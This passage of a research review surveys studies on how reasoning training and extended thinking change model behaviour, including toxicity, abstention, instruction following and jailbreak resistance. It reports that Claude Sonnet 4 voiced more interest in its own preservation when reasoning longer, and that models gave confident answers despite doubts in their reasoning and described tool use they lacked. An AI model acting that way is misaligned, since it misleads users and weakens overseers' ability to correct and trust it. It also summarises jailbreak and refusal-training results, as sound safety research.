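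Those two small models have similar scores because DeepScaleR's developers made it by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled model. Their toxicity scores are also close (23.6 and 23.3), as are the shares of short ethics questions on which they fail to give a verdict (46% and 50%). Most of DeepScaleR's difference from the chat model therefore probably existed before the reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-4B comparisons have a similar weakness because they use separately released thinking and non-thinking models. The right-hand column of the table is a poor test of the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

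The s1.1 results suggest, more specifically, that instructions influence these models less than they influence the chat models. The 1.5-billion-parameter chat model had a toxicity score of 10.5 when told to avoid toxic content and 27.5 when told to produce it. Its s1.1 version scored 41.3 and 43.3. In the privacy test, three examples of refusing to disclose details did little to stop the s1.1 models from disclosing them. But at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the s1.1 models leaked less than the chat models after three examples that encouraged leaking.

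Some of the ethics failures may come from not answering in the required format. Without examples, the smallest s1.1 model gave no usable verdict on any short question. With five examples, it gave one every time, though its accuracy was only 37%. This looks more like difficulty with the task format than a new reluctance to judge. The two larger s1.1 models kept withholding verdicts even with examples, so format cannot explain all of the failures.

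DeepSeek's distilled models also improved on some tests. They leaked far fewer private details, and their average accuracy on the long ethics questions rose from 41% to 68%. But that accuracy counts only the questions they answered, about a quarter of the total.

Whether these drops count as tradeoffs depends on what the models gained. Kini and colleagues report mathematics scores only for the smallest size:

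| 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH500 | Grade-school problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 49.8 | 70.7 | 6.7 |
| s1.1 | 42.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 82.8 | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.2 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The s1.1 model became worse at both mathematics and conduct, so its losses are evidence of a training recipe that didn't suit a model of that size. DeepScaleR gained the most in mathematics and had a much smaller rise in toxicity. If worse conduct were simply a result of better reasoning, DeepScaleR's toxicity should have risen more than s1.1's.

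Kini and colleagues suggest that the size of the losses follows from how far training moved a model's outputs, measured by KL divergence. On the news questions the s1.1 model had moved by 294 units, against 12 for the distilled model and 8 for DeepScaleR. Part of that distance may only reflect a new style of thinking. For a model that writes a working and then an answer, the total divides into two parts:

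D(working and answer) = D(working) + average D(answer, given the working)

A model can therefore have a large total even if its answers would barely differ with the working held fixed. Many small differences also add up over a long working. The researchers present the measure as a warning signal and say that it doesn't establish a cause.

### Abstention

The late-2025 news questions test whether a model will admit that it doesn't know. The percentages correspond to a set of 230 questions. All four of DeepSeek's distilled models declined to answer less often than their chat counterparts:

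| Model | Chat model declined | Distilled model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 37.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.4% | 0.4% |

The results for the 14-billion-parameter model closely fit the prediction about rewarded guessing. The share of its replies that contained the right answer rose from about 20% to 23%, while the share that were wrong rose from roughly 56% to 77%. However, this is not a direct test of the theory, because the model was trained to imitate R1 and was never itself rewarded for guessing. It may have copied the habit from R1.

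After reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR declined questions less often than its chat counterpart (13.9% against 29.1%), but Qwen3-4B-Thinking declined more often than its counterpart (23.9% against 15.7%). The s1.1 models declined far more, an average of 77% of the 2025 questions. They also declined 74% of the 2023 questions, even though their training data covered that period, so they hadn't become better at recognizing what they didn't know.

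This test also shows how a strict grader can exaggerate a drop. On the 2023 questions, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model matched the expected answer exactly 2.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the chat model. But another 18.2% of its replies contained the answer along with other words, up from 8.6%. Counting both kinds of reply, the distilled model scored 20.6% and the chat model 19.6%. The exact-match score fell mostly because the distilled model more often added words to the answer, although the instructions required the answer alone.

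### Instruction following, knowledge and refusal in larger models

Zhao and colleagues tested distilled models of up to 70 billion parameters. The next table compares four reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from, with the chat models' scores first. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, IFEval tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, and StrongReject measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

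| Reasoning model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 54.4 → 39.0 | 67.8 → 34.2 | 95.2 → 37.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 67.1 → 58.1 | 77.3 → 54.2 | 95.0 → 46.0 |
| s1.1-32B | 67.1 → 43.8 | 77.3 → 37.3 | 95.0 → 49.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.5 → 71.6 | 89.8 → 76.9 | 95.6 → 89.2 |

IFEval has just over 500 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about four points or less. Drops of 13 to 40 points are too large to be due to chance. Instruction following got worse in every model, even the 70-billion-parameter one, which kept its academic knowledge and most of its refusals.

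The two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same chat model, but OpenThinker scored 17 points higher than the other on IFEval and 14 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Differences in training data can therefore account for a large part of the drop in these scores. They made almost no difference to refusals, which roughly halved in both models.

On Live-Bench, the 70-billion-parameter model's data analysis score rose from 51.8 to 57.0, but its instruction following score fell from 85.4 to 71.9 and its language comprehension score from 43.8 to 33.1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to training data full of code, which resembles the benchmark's table-formatting tasks. They attribute the drops mostly to the model overlooking detailed instructions while it reasons.

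MT-Bench, a looser test in which GPT-4o rates conversations from 1 to 10, showed much less of this decline. On it, s1.1-32B scored 7.98 against the chat model's 8.32, although its IFEval score had halved. A reply can be helpful and well written but still break a rule that a program would catch. The distilled models' MT-Bench scores fell more in the second turn of a conversation than in the first.

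Results varied more for jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The 32-billion-parameter chat model resisted 13% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak test, and its two reasoning versions resisted 5% to 6%. The 70-billion-parameter model's resistance rose from 20% to 28% after reasoning training.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the thinking itself by making some models skip it, cutting it off partway in others, or replacing it with GPT-4o's summaries, all without retraining. The summaries restored part of s1.1-32B's instruction following and raised its MMLU-Pro score to 69.6, slightly above that of the chat model it came from. Even with some help from GPT-4o, that score suggests training had not erased the knowledge. The summaries did not help OpenThinker-32B follow instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 54.2 to 47.9.

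Skipping the thinking helped most with safety. Without it, the 70-billion-parameter model resisted 89% of jailbreaks, far more than the chat model it was trained from, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 71.6 to 41.2. So the model could still refuse, and something about thinking at length made it comply.

In the jailbreak test, about 80% of the model's reasoning traces were unsafe. The final answer was safe 21% of the time when the trace was unsafe, compared with 57% when the trace was safe. Unsafe reasoning may lead the model to an unsafe answer, but a more sophisticated attack could also cause both.

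In most of the comparisons, the reasoning models thought longer on prompts where they did worse than the chat model than on prompts where they did better. On IFEval, for instance, the 70-billion-parameter model used 508 tokens where it did worse and 380 where it did better. This doesn't show that longer thinking caused the worse results, since harder prompts may simply provoke more thinking. OpenThinker-7B also showed the opposite pattern on IFEval.

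### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Nearly all the large, well-matched losses so far come from models that learned by imitation. Huan and colleagues asked whether the training method was responsible. They first compared more than 20 published reasoning models with their starting models, using an index of how far gains in mathematics carried over:

index = 100 × (average relative change on other tests) / (average relative change in mathematics)

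If a model's mathematics scores rise by 20% and its scores elsewhere fall by 10%, the index is −50. In one comparison, the index on tests that need little reasoning, such as IFEval and questions about a given passage, was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning.

Differences in the starting models weaken the comparison. All six reinforcement learning models started from base models, which follow instructions poorly and have plenty of room to improve. Most of the imitation-trained models started from chat models, which had already been trained to follow instructions and had more of that ability to lose. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain exaggerates the result. This may partly explain s1.1-7B's index of −166.

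Huan and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, using each method to train the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, they filtered solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to make the training set. For reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Training ran for 140 steps of 512 problems each, or about one and a half passes through the set, the same as for imitation.

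The model trained by reinforcement learning improved at mathematics and kept or improved its other abilities, while the one trained by imitation often lost general ability. The two methods also changed the model's outputs by very different amounts:

| Measure of change from the base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on mathematics problems | 0.084 | 0.372 |
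| KL divergence on IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average shift in token rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The last row shows where the trained model's chosen tokens typically ranked in the base model's list of likely next tokens. The KL figures show that reinforcement learning changed the model much less on instructions than on mathematics, while imitation changed it substantially on both.

In one example, the models were asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angular brackets. The reinforcement learning model departed from the tokens the base model favoured in 14 places, and several of these were clearly related to the task, including the brackets themselves. The imitation model did so in 158 places, including words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of reasoning through a mathematics problem.

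Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving away from the starting model, but Huan and colleagues turned it off, so reinforcement learning had no special protection in this experiment. However, the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. The right rate differs between methods, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but imitation at a lower rate might have done less damage.

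A second pair of models supports the main finding. General-Reasoner, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, had an index of +39 on the tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues built an imitation version from 232,000 examples that covered mathematics, business and other subjects. Its index was −57, so broader subject matter did not by itself prevent the loss.

The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the explanation after further experiments. It now identifies the main cause of successful transfer as on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has produced itself. This training can be reinforcement learning or supervised. For example, a developer could have a model write many solutions, discard the wrong ones and train it to imitate the rest, which doesn't require it to adopt another model's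 style.

This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the model closer to its original behavior. It also means that whether a model was trained by imitation or reinforcement learning only roughly predicts how much its other abilities decline. OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B were both trained to imitate another model's solutions, but their IFEval scores differed by 17 points.

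### The safety tax

When a reasoning model has become less safe, a developer may give it safety training, but this can also make its reasoning worse. Researchers call this loss the safety tax.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the safety tax in s1.1-7B. They trained the model on three existing safety datasets, each of which pairs requests with reasoning about whether to comply and a safe response. Other models or people had written this material, and the researchers suspected that its unfamiliar style caused the tax, so they had s1.1-7B rewrite it in its own words. They kept the original passage if the rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the rewriting task instead of a rewrite. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the revised datasets.

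The reasoning score in the following table is the average of four tests: GPQA Diamond, MATH500, grade-school mathematics and MMLU-Pro. The safety score is the average of three tests with 663 harmful requests in total.

| Safety training | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
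| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

The clearest result is in the R1-ACT rows. Both versions reached the same safety score, but the one trained on the rewritten data kept twice as much reasoning performance. Reaching that level of safety therefore did not require the other version's additional 21-point loss, which was a side effect of its training data.

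Rewriting recovered about 77% of the reasoning lost with DirectRefusal and 58% with R1-ACT, but only 20% with STAR-1. Every rewritten version still scored at least nine points below the untrained model. The remaining loss may be unavoidable, or rewriting may have removed only part of an avoidable problem. Only a better recipe that closes the gap could settle the question.

Some of the tax may also be a measurement artefact. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score roughly 10%. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on more than 12,000 questions, which is too far below chance to be explained by a lack of knowledge. It was probably failing to give a gradable answer, perhaps because it used up the 5,000 tokens allowed for thinking and answering.

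"Equally safe" here means equally safe on particular tests. The models trained on R1-ACT scored about 98% on the three main safety tests, but on a fourth, BeaverTails, 40% of their responses were harmful. Rewriting the DirectRefusal data lowered resistance to WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%.

Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to restore effective refusals. A model could hardly learn what is harmful from so few examples, so reasoning training must have suppressed its use of that knowledge without erasing it. If so, the model may not need the heavy safety training that causes much of the safety tax.

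Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, changed the training objective as well as the data. Their method, PreSafe, builds on the observation that distilled models refuse much more reliably with their thinking turned off. It works in three steps:

1. Collect decisions to refuse or comply from a safe model, such as the same reasoning model without its thinking.
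2. Train a small classifier to predict those decisions from the request alone.
3. Train the reasoning model so that its internal activity, before it starts to think, also predicts the classifier's verdict.

During the third step the model also practises refusing harmful requests immediately and reasoning through harmless ones. The total loss is

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × error in predicting the verdict

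where λ sets how much the early decision matters. The developers discard the extra components after training, so the finished model costs no more to run.

PreSafe was tested on six reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. Before PreSafe, the models failed to refuse between 26% and 67% of the 313 requests in StrongReject. Afterwards, they failed to refuse between 3% and 7%. With SafeChain, an older method that trains on safe reasoning, the models still failed to refuse at least 39%, and both Qwen3 models became less safe than before.

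Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning performance on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond remained comparable to the original models'. If this holds on other tests, it is stronger evidence against a true limit than the rewriting experiment, because it leaves little or no loss to explain. The result doesn't show which part of the method prevented the loss. It may have been the early decision, but the harmless requests with reasoned answers also trained the model on skills it might otherwise have lost.

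Several reasoning models became much safer through extra training and kept most or all of their reasoning ability, which weakens the claim that a model can't have both. These results don't prove that a developer could have avoided the original loss of safety when teaching the model to reason.

### From small open models to the frontier

Leading developers train far larger models with more elaborate recipes, so these experiments can only suggest how reasoning training affects those models. Encouragingly, the damage is often smaller in larger models. Huan and colleagues' index for tests that need little reasoning improves from −166 for s1.1-7B to −37 for s1.1-32B, and from −35 to −25 for the same two sizes of OpenThinker2. In Zhao and colleagues' results, OpenThinker lost 34 points on IFEval at 7 billion parameters and 23 at 32 billion. The pattern is less consistent for toxicity, which rose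 in Kini and colleagues' s1.1 models by 28 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9 at 7 billion and 17 at 14 billion.

The training method should also help if frontier developers rely mainly on reinforcement learning. But Huan and colleagues' model stayed close to its starting point after only 140 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Small changes at each step could still add up to a large one over a run that long. Developers also combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1, so a finished model may not fit either category.

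The other parts of the training probably matter more. The s1.1 models learned from worked solutions and had no later stage to repair the damage. Released models often get such a stage, like the later rounds that improved R1's instruction following, or replay like that used for Jupiter-N. If a developer tests and trains for a property, a drop as large as those in s1.1 is therefore unlikely to reach users unnoticed.

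Properties that nobody tests are a greater concern. Kini and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for several model families and found that safety was the only one of their six areas that most reports covered. By their count, the reports for o1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 also covered stereotyping, but not toxicity, privacy, ethical judgement or questions about events after the training data ended. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Without scores from before and after reasoning training, outsiders cannot tell whether it made a frontier model worse in those areas, or whether later training reversed the decline.

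## Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Outsiders can rarely test a frontier model as it was before reasoning training, but they can often turn its reasoning off. Some developers provide a thinking mode, others offer a reasoning budget or a choice of effort levels, and anyone can ask for more or less reasoning in the prompt. The weights stay the same, so a reliable difference in results must come from what the model does while answering.

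Such a test covers only part of the gap between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from. The gap has two parts:

thinking on − ordinary model = (thinking on − thinking off) + (thinking off − ordinary model)

Switching thinking on and off in the same model measures the effect of thinking, but not the effect of training on the weights. The training effect can be large even when the thinking effect is zero. Suppose an ordinary model scores 80 on a test of tact, and the reasoning model made from it scores 70 with thinking off and 72 with thinking on. Comparing the two modes would show a slight benefit from reasoning, although the new model scores 8 points lower than the old one even with thinking on.

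In other cases, the reasoning itself seems to cause the problem. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model in Zhao and colleagues' audit resisted far more jailbreaks when it skipped its reasoning.

### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Standard arithmetic benchmarks didn't show the effect, so they built their own tasks, mainly of three kinds:

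- Counting: a very easy question surrounded by irrelevant numbers or computer code.
- Prediction: estimating a student's grade from several details, some of them misleading.
- Deduction: working out from a long list of clues which of five people in a row has which name, favourite food and so on.

In one counting question, the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model has to calculate how many fruits the user has. The answer to every question of this kind is 2, regardless of the distractions. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with numerical distractions and 2,500 with distracting snippets of Python code. Each question has one to five distractions.

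The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a set amount of reasoning, such as 0, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, or set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. In the natural version, they gave no budget, had the model answer each question five times, and ranked the answers by length. The controlled version is better evidence that length causes errors, since in the natural version a model may write more because it is already confused.

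With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every counting question right. In the controlled version, as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with numerical distractions and about 80% with code. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in the natural version, where its accuracy on questions with five numerical distractions was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The controlled version didn't show this pattern, so R1's confusion may have made its answers longer, rather than longer answers causing the confusion. OpenAI's o3 had fairly stable accuracy with numerical distractions when the researchers set its effort level. With code, its accuracy was lower overall but improved as it reasoned more.

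The written reasoning partly shows what went wrong. Models focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractions but tended to apply a memorized solution when a question resembled a famous puzzle. On the grade predictions, models shifted from sensible predictors to plausible but wrong ones when they reasoned for longer, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues also report that all nine models got worse at the deduction puzzles with extended reasoning. On separate safety questions, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

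These tasks show that extra reasoning can do harm, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to bring out the problem. Other work has found similar behaviour in less artificial settings. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) summarizes several earlier experiments and reports that accuracy tends to rise with reasoning length at first, then fall as the output becomes repetitive. Much of the extra length is self-revision, and a model sometimes reaches the right answer, then revises it and ends with a wrong one after more reasoning.

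### Newer models and harder problems

No one seems to have published a rerun of the counting, prediction and deduction tasks on 2026 models. In experiments with other tasks, reasoning helps a lot when a problem is hard enough to need it, and some of the new failures happen because models run out of time or space.

Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, including sudoku. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check. In the simplest test, the model sees the puzzle as text and has to return every move in a single reply. GPT-5.2 improved enormously as its effort setting rose:

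| GPT-5.2's effort setting | Puzzles solved out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3% |
| Low | 7 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 28 | 9.3% |
| High | 62 | 20.7% |
| Maximum | 81 | 27.0% |

At maximum effort, however, 35% of the requests failed without returning an answer. All of these failures occurred between one and four hours into the request, and 62% occurred between the second and third hour, which suggests a time limit on the server. The success rate is 27% if the failed requests are counted as unsolved and about 42% if they are left out. The higher figure is probably too high, because the model is likely to run out of time on the harder puzzles.

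GPT-5.2 solved 19 more puzzles at maximum effort than at high effort, but the service was much less dependable, which is a tradeoff for anyone who needs an answer. The lower dependability isn't evidence that longer reasoning made the model worse at logic, and a longer time limit might remove much of the problem.

Turning on extended thinking had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.6, raising the share of puzzles it solved from 0.3% to 27.3%. In another test, the model worked without extended thinking but could make moves, check the board and correct its mistakes. On a smaller set of 30 puzzles, it solved nine (30.0%) at its default effort and seven (23.3%) at maximum effort. The lower score at maximum effort could easily be chance, because the difference is only two puzzles and Waugh ran each test once.

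McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets also help on other difficult work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they gave models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, far more than usual, on five benchmarks. Scores rose substantially on research-level mathematics, expert knowledge questions and tasks in a computer terminal. Earlier cybersecurity tests with even larger budgets gave the same result.

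This study was not designed to find harm from overthinking. In one of its two conditions, the researchers told the model whether each submission was right and stopped at the first correct one, so more tokens could never turn a success into a failure. They also limited the reasoning in each call to 16,000 tokens, the amount at which accuracy on the expert knowledge benchmark reportedly peaks. A larger total budget therefore mostly allowed more steps and attempts rather than a longer chain of reasoning.

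*HyperLogic* (2026) tested newer models at their highest effort settings on 195 long logic problems in Chinese. On the hardest third, Claude Opus 5 typically used 73,400 reasoning tokens when it was right and only 9,500 when it was wrong. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 11,900 tokens for right answers and 26,400 for wrong ones. Claude may sometimes have stopped too early, and Doubao may sometimes have gone on too long. But the tests didn't vary the reasoning budget, so these figures can't show how either model would have done with more or less reasoning.

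Another model, GLM-5.3, reached its limit of 131,000 output tokens without a usable answer in 99 of 585 runs (about 17%). GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also tended to keep checking after they had drafted a complete answer. In runs that finished, each wrote an average of more than 6,000 tokens after that draft. Some of the apparent downside of reasoning therefore comes from models failing to stop.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning helps most when the model explores different, relevant approaches and can reliably judge them, and that the extra length is not itself the source of improvement. In a logic puzzle, the model can try a move and check it against the rules. Counting an apple and an orange needs no exploration, so extra reasoning adds little and creates more chances for error.

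### Instructions and honesty on fresh questions

We can learn little from puzzle accuracy about whether reasoning harms other behavior. The FlagEval team at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, compared reasoning models with "non-thinking counterparts" on a wider range of tests (*FlagEval Findings Report*, 2025). To reduce the chance that models had seen the questions in training, the team wrote new questions or collected recent ones, including 41 problems from college courses and 31 word puzzles that *The New York Times* had published since May 2025. Each model answered every question four times.

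The reasoning models were consistently better at challenging problems. On instructions that a program can check, only Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. More of the reasoning models had trouble following instructions over several turns of conversation. Instruction following fell in every experiment with distilled models, but the results on program-checked instructions show that this doesn't happen with all reasoning models.

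The FlagEval comparison only partly tests the switch. It compared some reasoning models with the same model with thinking turned off, but compared others with separate chat models built on the same base. Differences between separate models could come from their training. The question sets were also small, and the team warns that many error bars are wide.

The team also compared what models wrote in their reasoning with what they told the user. Models often expressed clear uncertainty in the reasoning and then gave a confident answer. Sometimes the final answer differed from the one the reasoning had reached. Many leading models also described web searches or calculations with tools they had no access to. When a model's answer leaves out doubts that appear in its reasoning, the model has at least some of the information it needs to be cautious, but the user doesn't benefit from it. The evidence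 is rough because the team used GPT-4.1 mini to look for these problems and checked only a sample by hand.

### Emotional support and a withdrawn claim

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest use of these designs in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, which studies how tactfully 49 models respond to people who are grieving, lonely, burned out or otherwise distressed. GPT-5.5 plays the person in a three-turn conversation, starting from a written scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scores the tested model from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, such as how accurately it reflects the person's feelings and whether it remembers what they said earlier.

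One of the nine is advice restraint. A model scores low if it offers solutions to someone who is clearly venting, and high if it withholds unrequested advice or offers it gently after properly acknowledging the person's situation.

The researchers first compared three reasoning models, o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with recent chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The reasoning models scored lower on eight of the nine dimensions. Both groups scored close to the maximum on the ninth, handling safety risks. An earlier version of the study concluded that "reasoning-mode tuning" made models worse at restraint.

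The comparison was flawed because the reasoning models were older. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4, one of the models it was compared with, in March 2026. When Huang and colleagues instead compared o1 with GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model from the same period, o1 scored higher on all nine dimensions, by an average of 0.85 points. Reasoning could have appeared harmful because chat models had improved for nearly a year.

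They then ran a controlled test of advice restraint. They took 11 models with a thinking mode or adjustable effort and ran each one with reasoning on and off, mostly on 24 to 27 shared scenarios. A positive number in the table means that the model showed more restraint with reasoning on:

| Model | Change with reasoning on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.51 | +0.77 to +2.26 |
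| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.15 | +0.67 to +1.65 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.39 | −0.47 to +1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.33 | +0.08 to +0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.21 | −0.19 to +0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.13 | −0.56 to +0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.58 to +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | −0.54 to +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | −0.56 to +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.38 | −0.82 to +0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.55 | −1.41 to +0.33 |

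None of the 11 models scored significantly lower, and three scored higher. The average change was +0.17, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.57. Huang and colleagues withdrew their claim and published the original numbers alongside the new ones.

The average leans positive because of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without them it is −0.09, with an interval from −0.28 to +0.12. The Qwen result may also be partly an artefact. In another part of the study, private reasoning leaked into the replies in 28% of that model's conversations, and the judge marked them down for it. If such leaks were more common with reasoning off, turning reasoning on would seem to improve the model's tact even if it only kept this text out of the replies.

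The test is good evidence against a large general effect. The separate reasoning models had trailed the chat models by about two points on advice restraint, and no interval in the table extends that far below zero. Particular models could still lose a few tenths of a point. The researchers report the test for only one of the nine dimensions, so it doesn't show whether thinking affects the other seven on which the reasoning models had scored lower.

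The evidence also does not fully justify the withdrawal. The original claim was about "tuning", and switching reasoning on and off in the same model cannot test what tuning did to the weights. The reasoning model GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 points lower on restraint than the chat model GLM-4-9B. Some of that gap could come from reasoning training and persist with the thinking turned off. The 11-model test shows that reasoning at answer time is an unlikely cause of such gaps, but the effect of the training is still unknown.

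### The drop that one instruction reversed

The same study found that advice restraint fell by 2.44 points from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, with an interval of 1.67 to 3.17. No other change between successive versions in the study lowered it by more than half a point.

This is easy to miss in the overall average, which fell by just 0.32. A loss of 2.44 on one of nine equally weighted dimensions lowers the average by only 0.27. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 on some dimensions, including remembering what the person had said.

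In one scenario, a shop owner is upset that an old friend has broken a confidence. In the second turn he tells the model, "I don't need a huddle script right now." GPT-5 responds warmly in the third turn but still gives him three bulleted suggestions, while GPT-4.1 offers to keep listening. The judge gave GPT-5 a 4 and GPT-4.1 a 9. Huang and colleagues chose this example from among the largest differences, so it illustrates the problem but not its typical severity.

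Reasoning may explain the difference between GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model, and GPT-5, a reasoning model. The 11-model test doesn't settle this because it included GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 too heavily for helpfulness, but they say they cannot test this from outside the company.

They could test whether GPT-5 had lost the ability to hold back. They ran 30 scenarios twice with the same model, once with a standard prompt for emotional support and once with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. These are the results for five of the nine models:

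| Model | Standard prompt | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 8.33 | +4.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 | +0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 | +3.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.53 | 9.63 | +2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.63 | 9.58 | +0.95 |

(GPT-5's change is an average over matched scenarios, so it differs slightly from the difference between its two scores.)

This pattern suggests suppression, meaning that GPT-5 could still listen without giving advice but usually didn't by default. A short instruction doesn't change a model's weights and is unlikely to teach it how to comfort someone. If GPT-5 had lost the ability, it should still have scored below GPT-4.1 when both received the instruction, but it scored slightly higher.

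Advice restraint is supposed to include recognizing whether a person wants advice, but the added instruction makes most of that decision for the model. The result shows that GPT-5 could hold back when told to, but not that it could still tell when holding back was appropriate. A stronger test would also include people who want practical help but don't ask for it directly, and check whether the instructed model fails to help them.

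The table also makes reasoning a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o, an older chat model, had a lower default score than GPT-5 and recovered more. GPT-4.1 was unusually restrained for an OpenAI model, and GPT-5's drop was partly a return towards earlier behaviour.

### How much the AI judge matters

All of these scores depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 to rescore the conversations from the instruction test. In both sets of new scores, GPT-5 improved significantly and GPT-4.1 did not. But GPT-5's improvement was 1.67 points in one and 1.50 in the other, less than half of the 3.46 points in Claude's scores.

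The judges disagreed mainly about GPT-5's ordinary behaviour, which Claude scored at 5.91 and the other two scored between 8.1 and 8.5. This also affects the 2.44-point drop from GPT-4.1, which was calculated from Claude's scores. If GPT-5's score should be about 8.3, it is level with the 8.27 that Claude gave GPT-4.1. Some drop may remain, since GPT-5.4 scored every model family higher than Claude did and might also score GPT-4.1 higher. The published interval greatly understates the uncertainty in the size of the drop, because it accounts for the choice of scenarios but not the choice of judge.

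Two other checks support the direction of the change. The researchers replaced the simulated user with each of three other models on ten scenarios, and GPT-5 still scored lower than GPT-4.1 every time, by 1.38 to 2.22 points. They also ran a program that searched for phrases typical of unsolicited advice, such as "you should" or "have you tried", and found them in about 35% of GPT-5's turns and 18% of GPT-4.1's. This measure is crude, but it doesn't depend on how an AI judge rates tact.

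Whether people would mind the extra advice is harder to say. Huang and colleagues had AI judges score real support conversations between people, and the judges ranked them similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between Claude and each of the others. Agreement with the participants was much weaker. On 65 conversations, Claude's scores had these rank correlations with their ratings (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none):

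| What the participants rated | Correlation with Claude's scores |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the support, rated by the person giving it | 0.40 |
| Relevance of the support, rated by the person receiving it | 0.30 |
| Empathy, rated by the person receiving it | 0.17 |
| How much the distress had eased by the end | 0.06 |

The researchers emphasize the highest figure and note that people often agree only modestly about such conversations, with correlations of around 0.3 to 0.5. Most participants also gave high ratings, which leaves little variation for a judge to predict. But the highest figure reflects helpers' opinions of their own work. Claude's scores were only weakly related to how much empathy the distressed person felt, and almost unrelated to whether they felt better.

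The AI judges may all score support by a standard that many users don't share. This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-5 gives worse emotional support. It matters little for the finding that GPT-5 gives more unrequested advice, because the phrase count shows the same thing. Huang and colleagues propose having at least three people score at least 30 conversations with the same rubric, but they haven't yet run that test.

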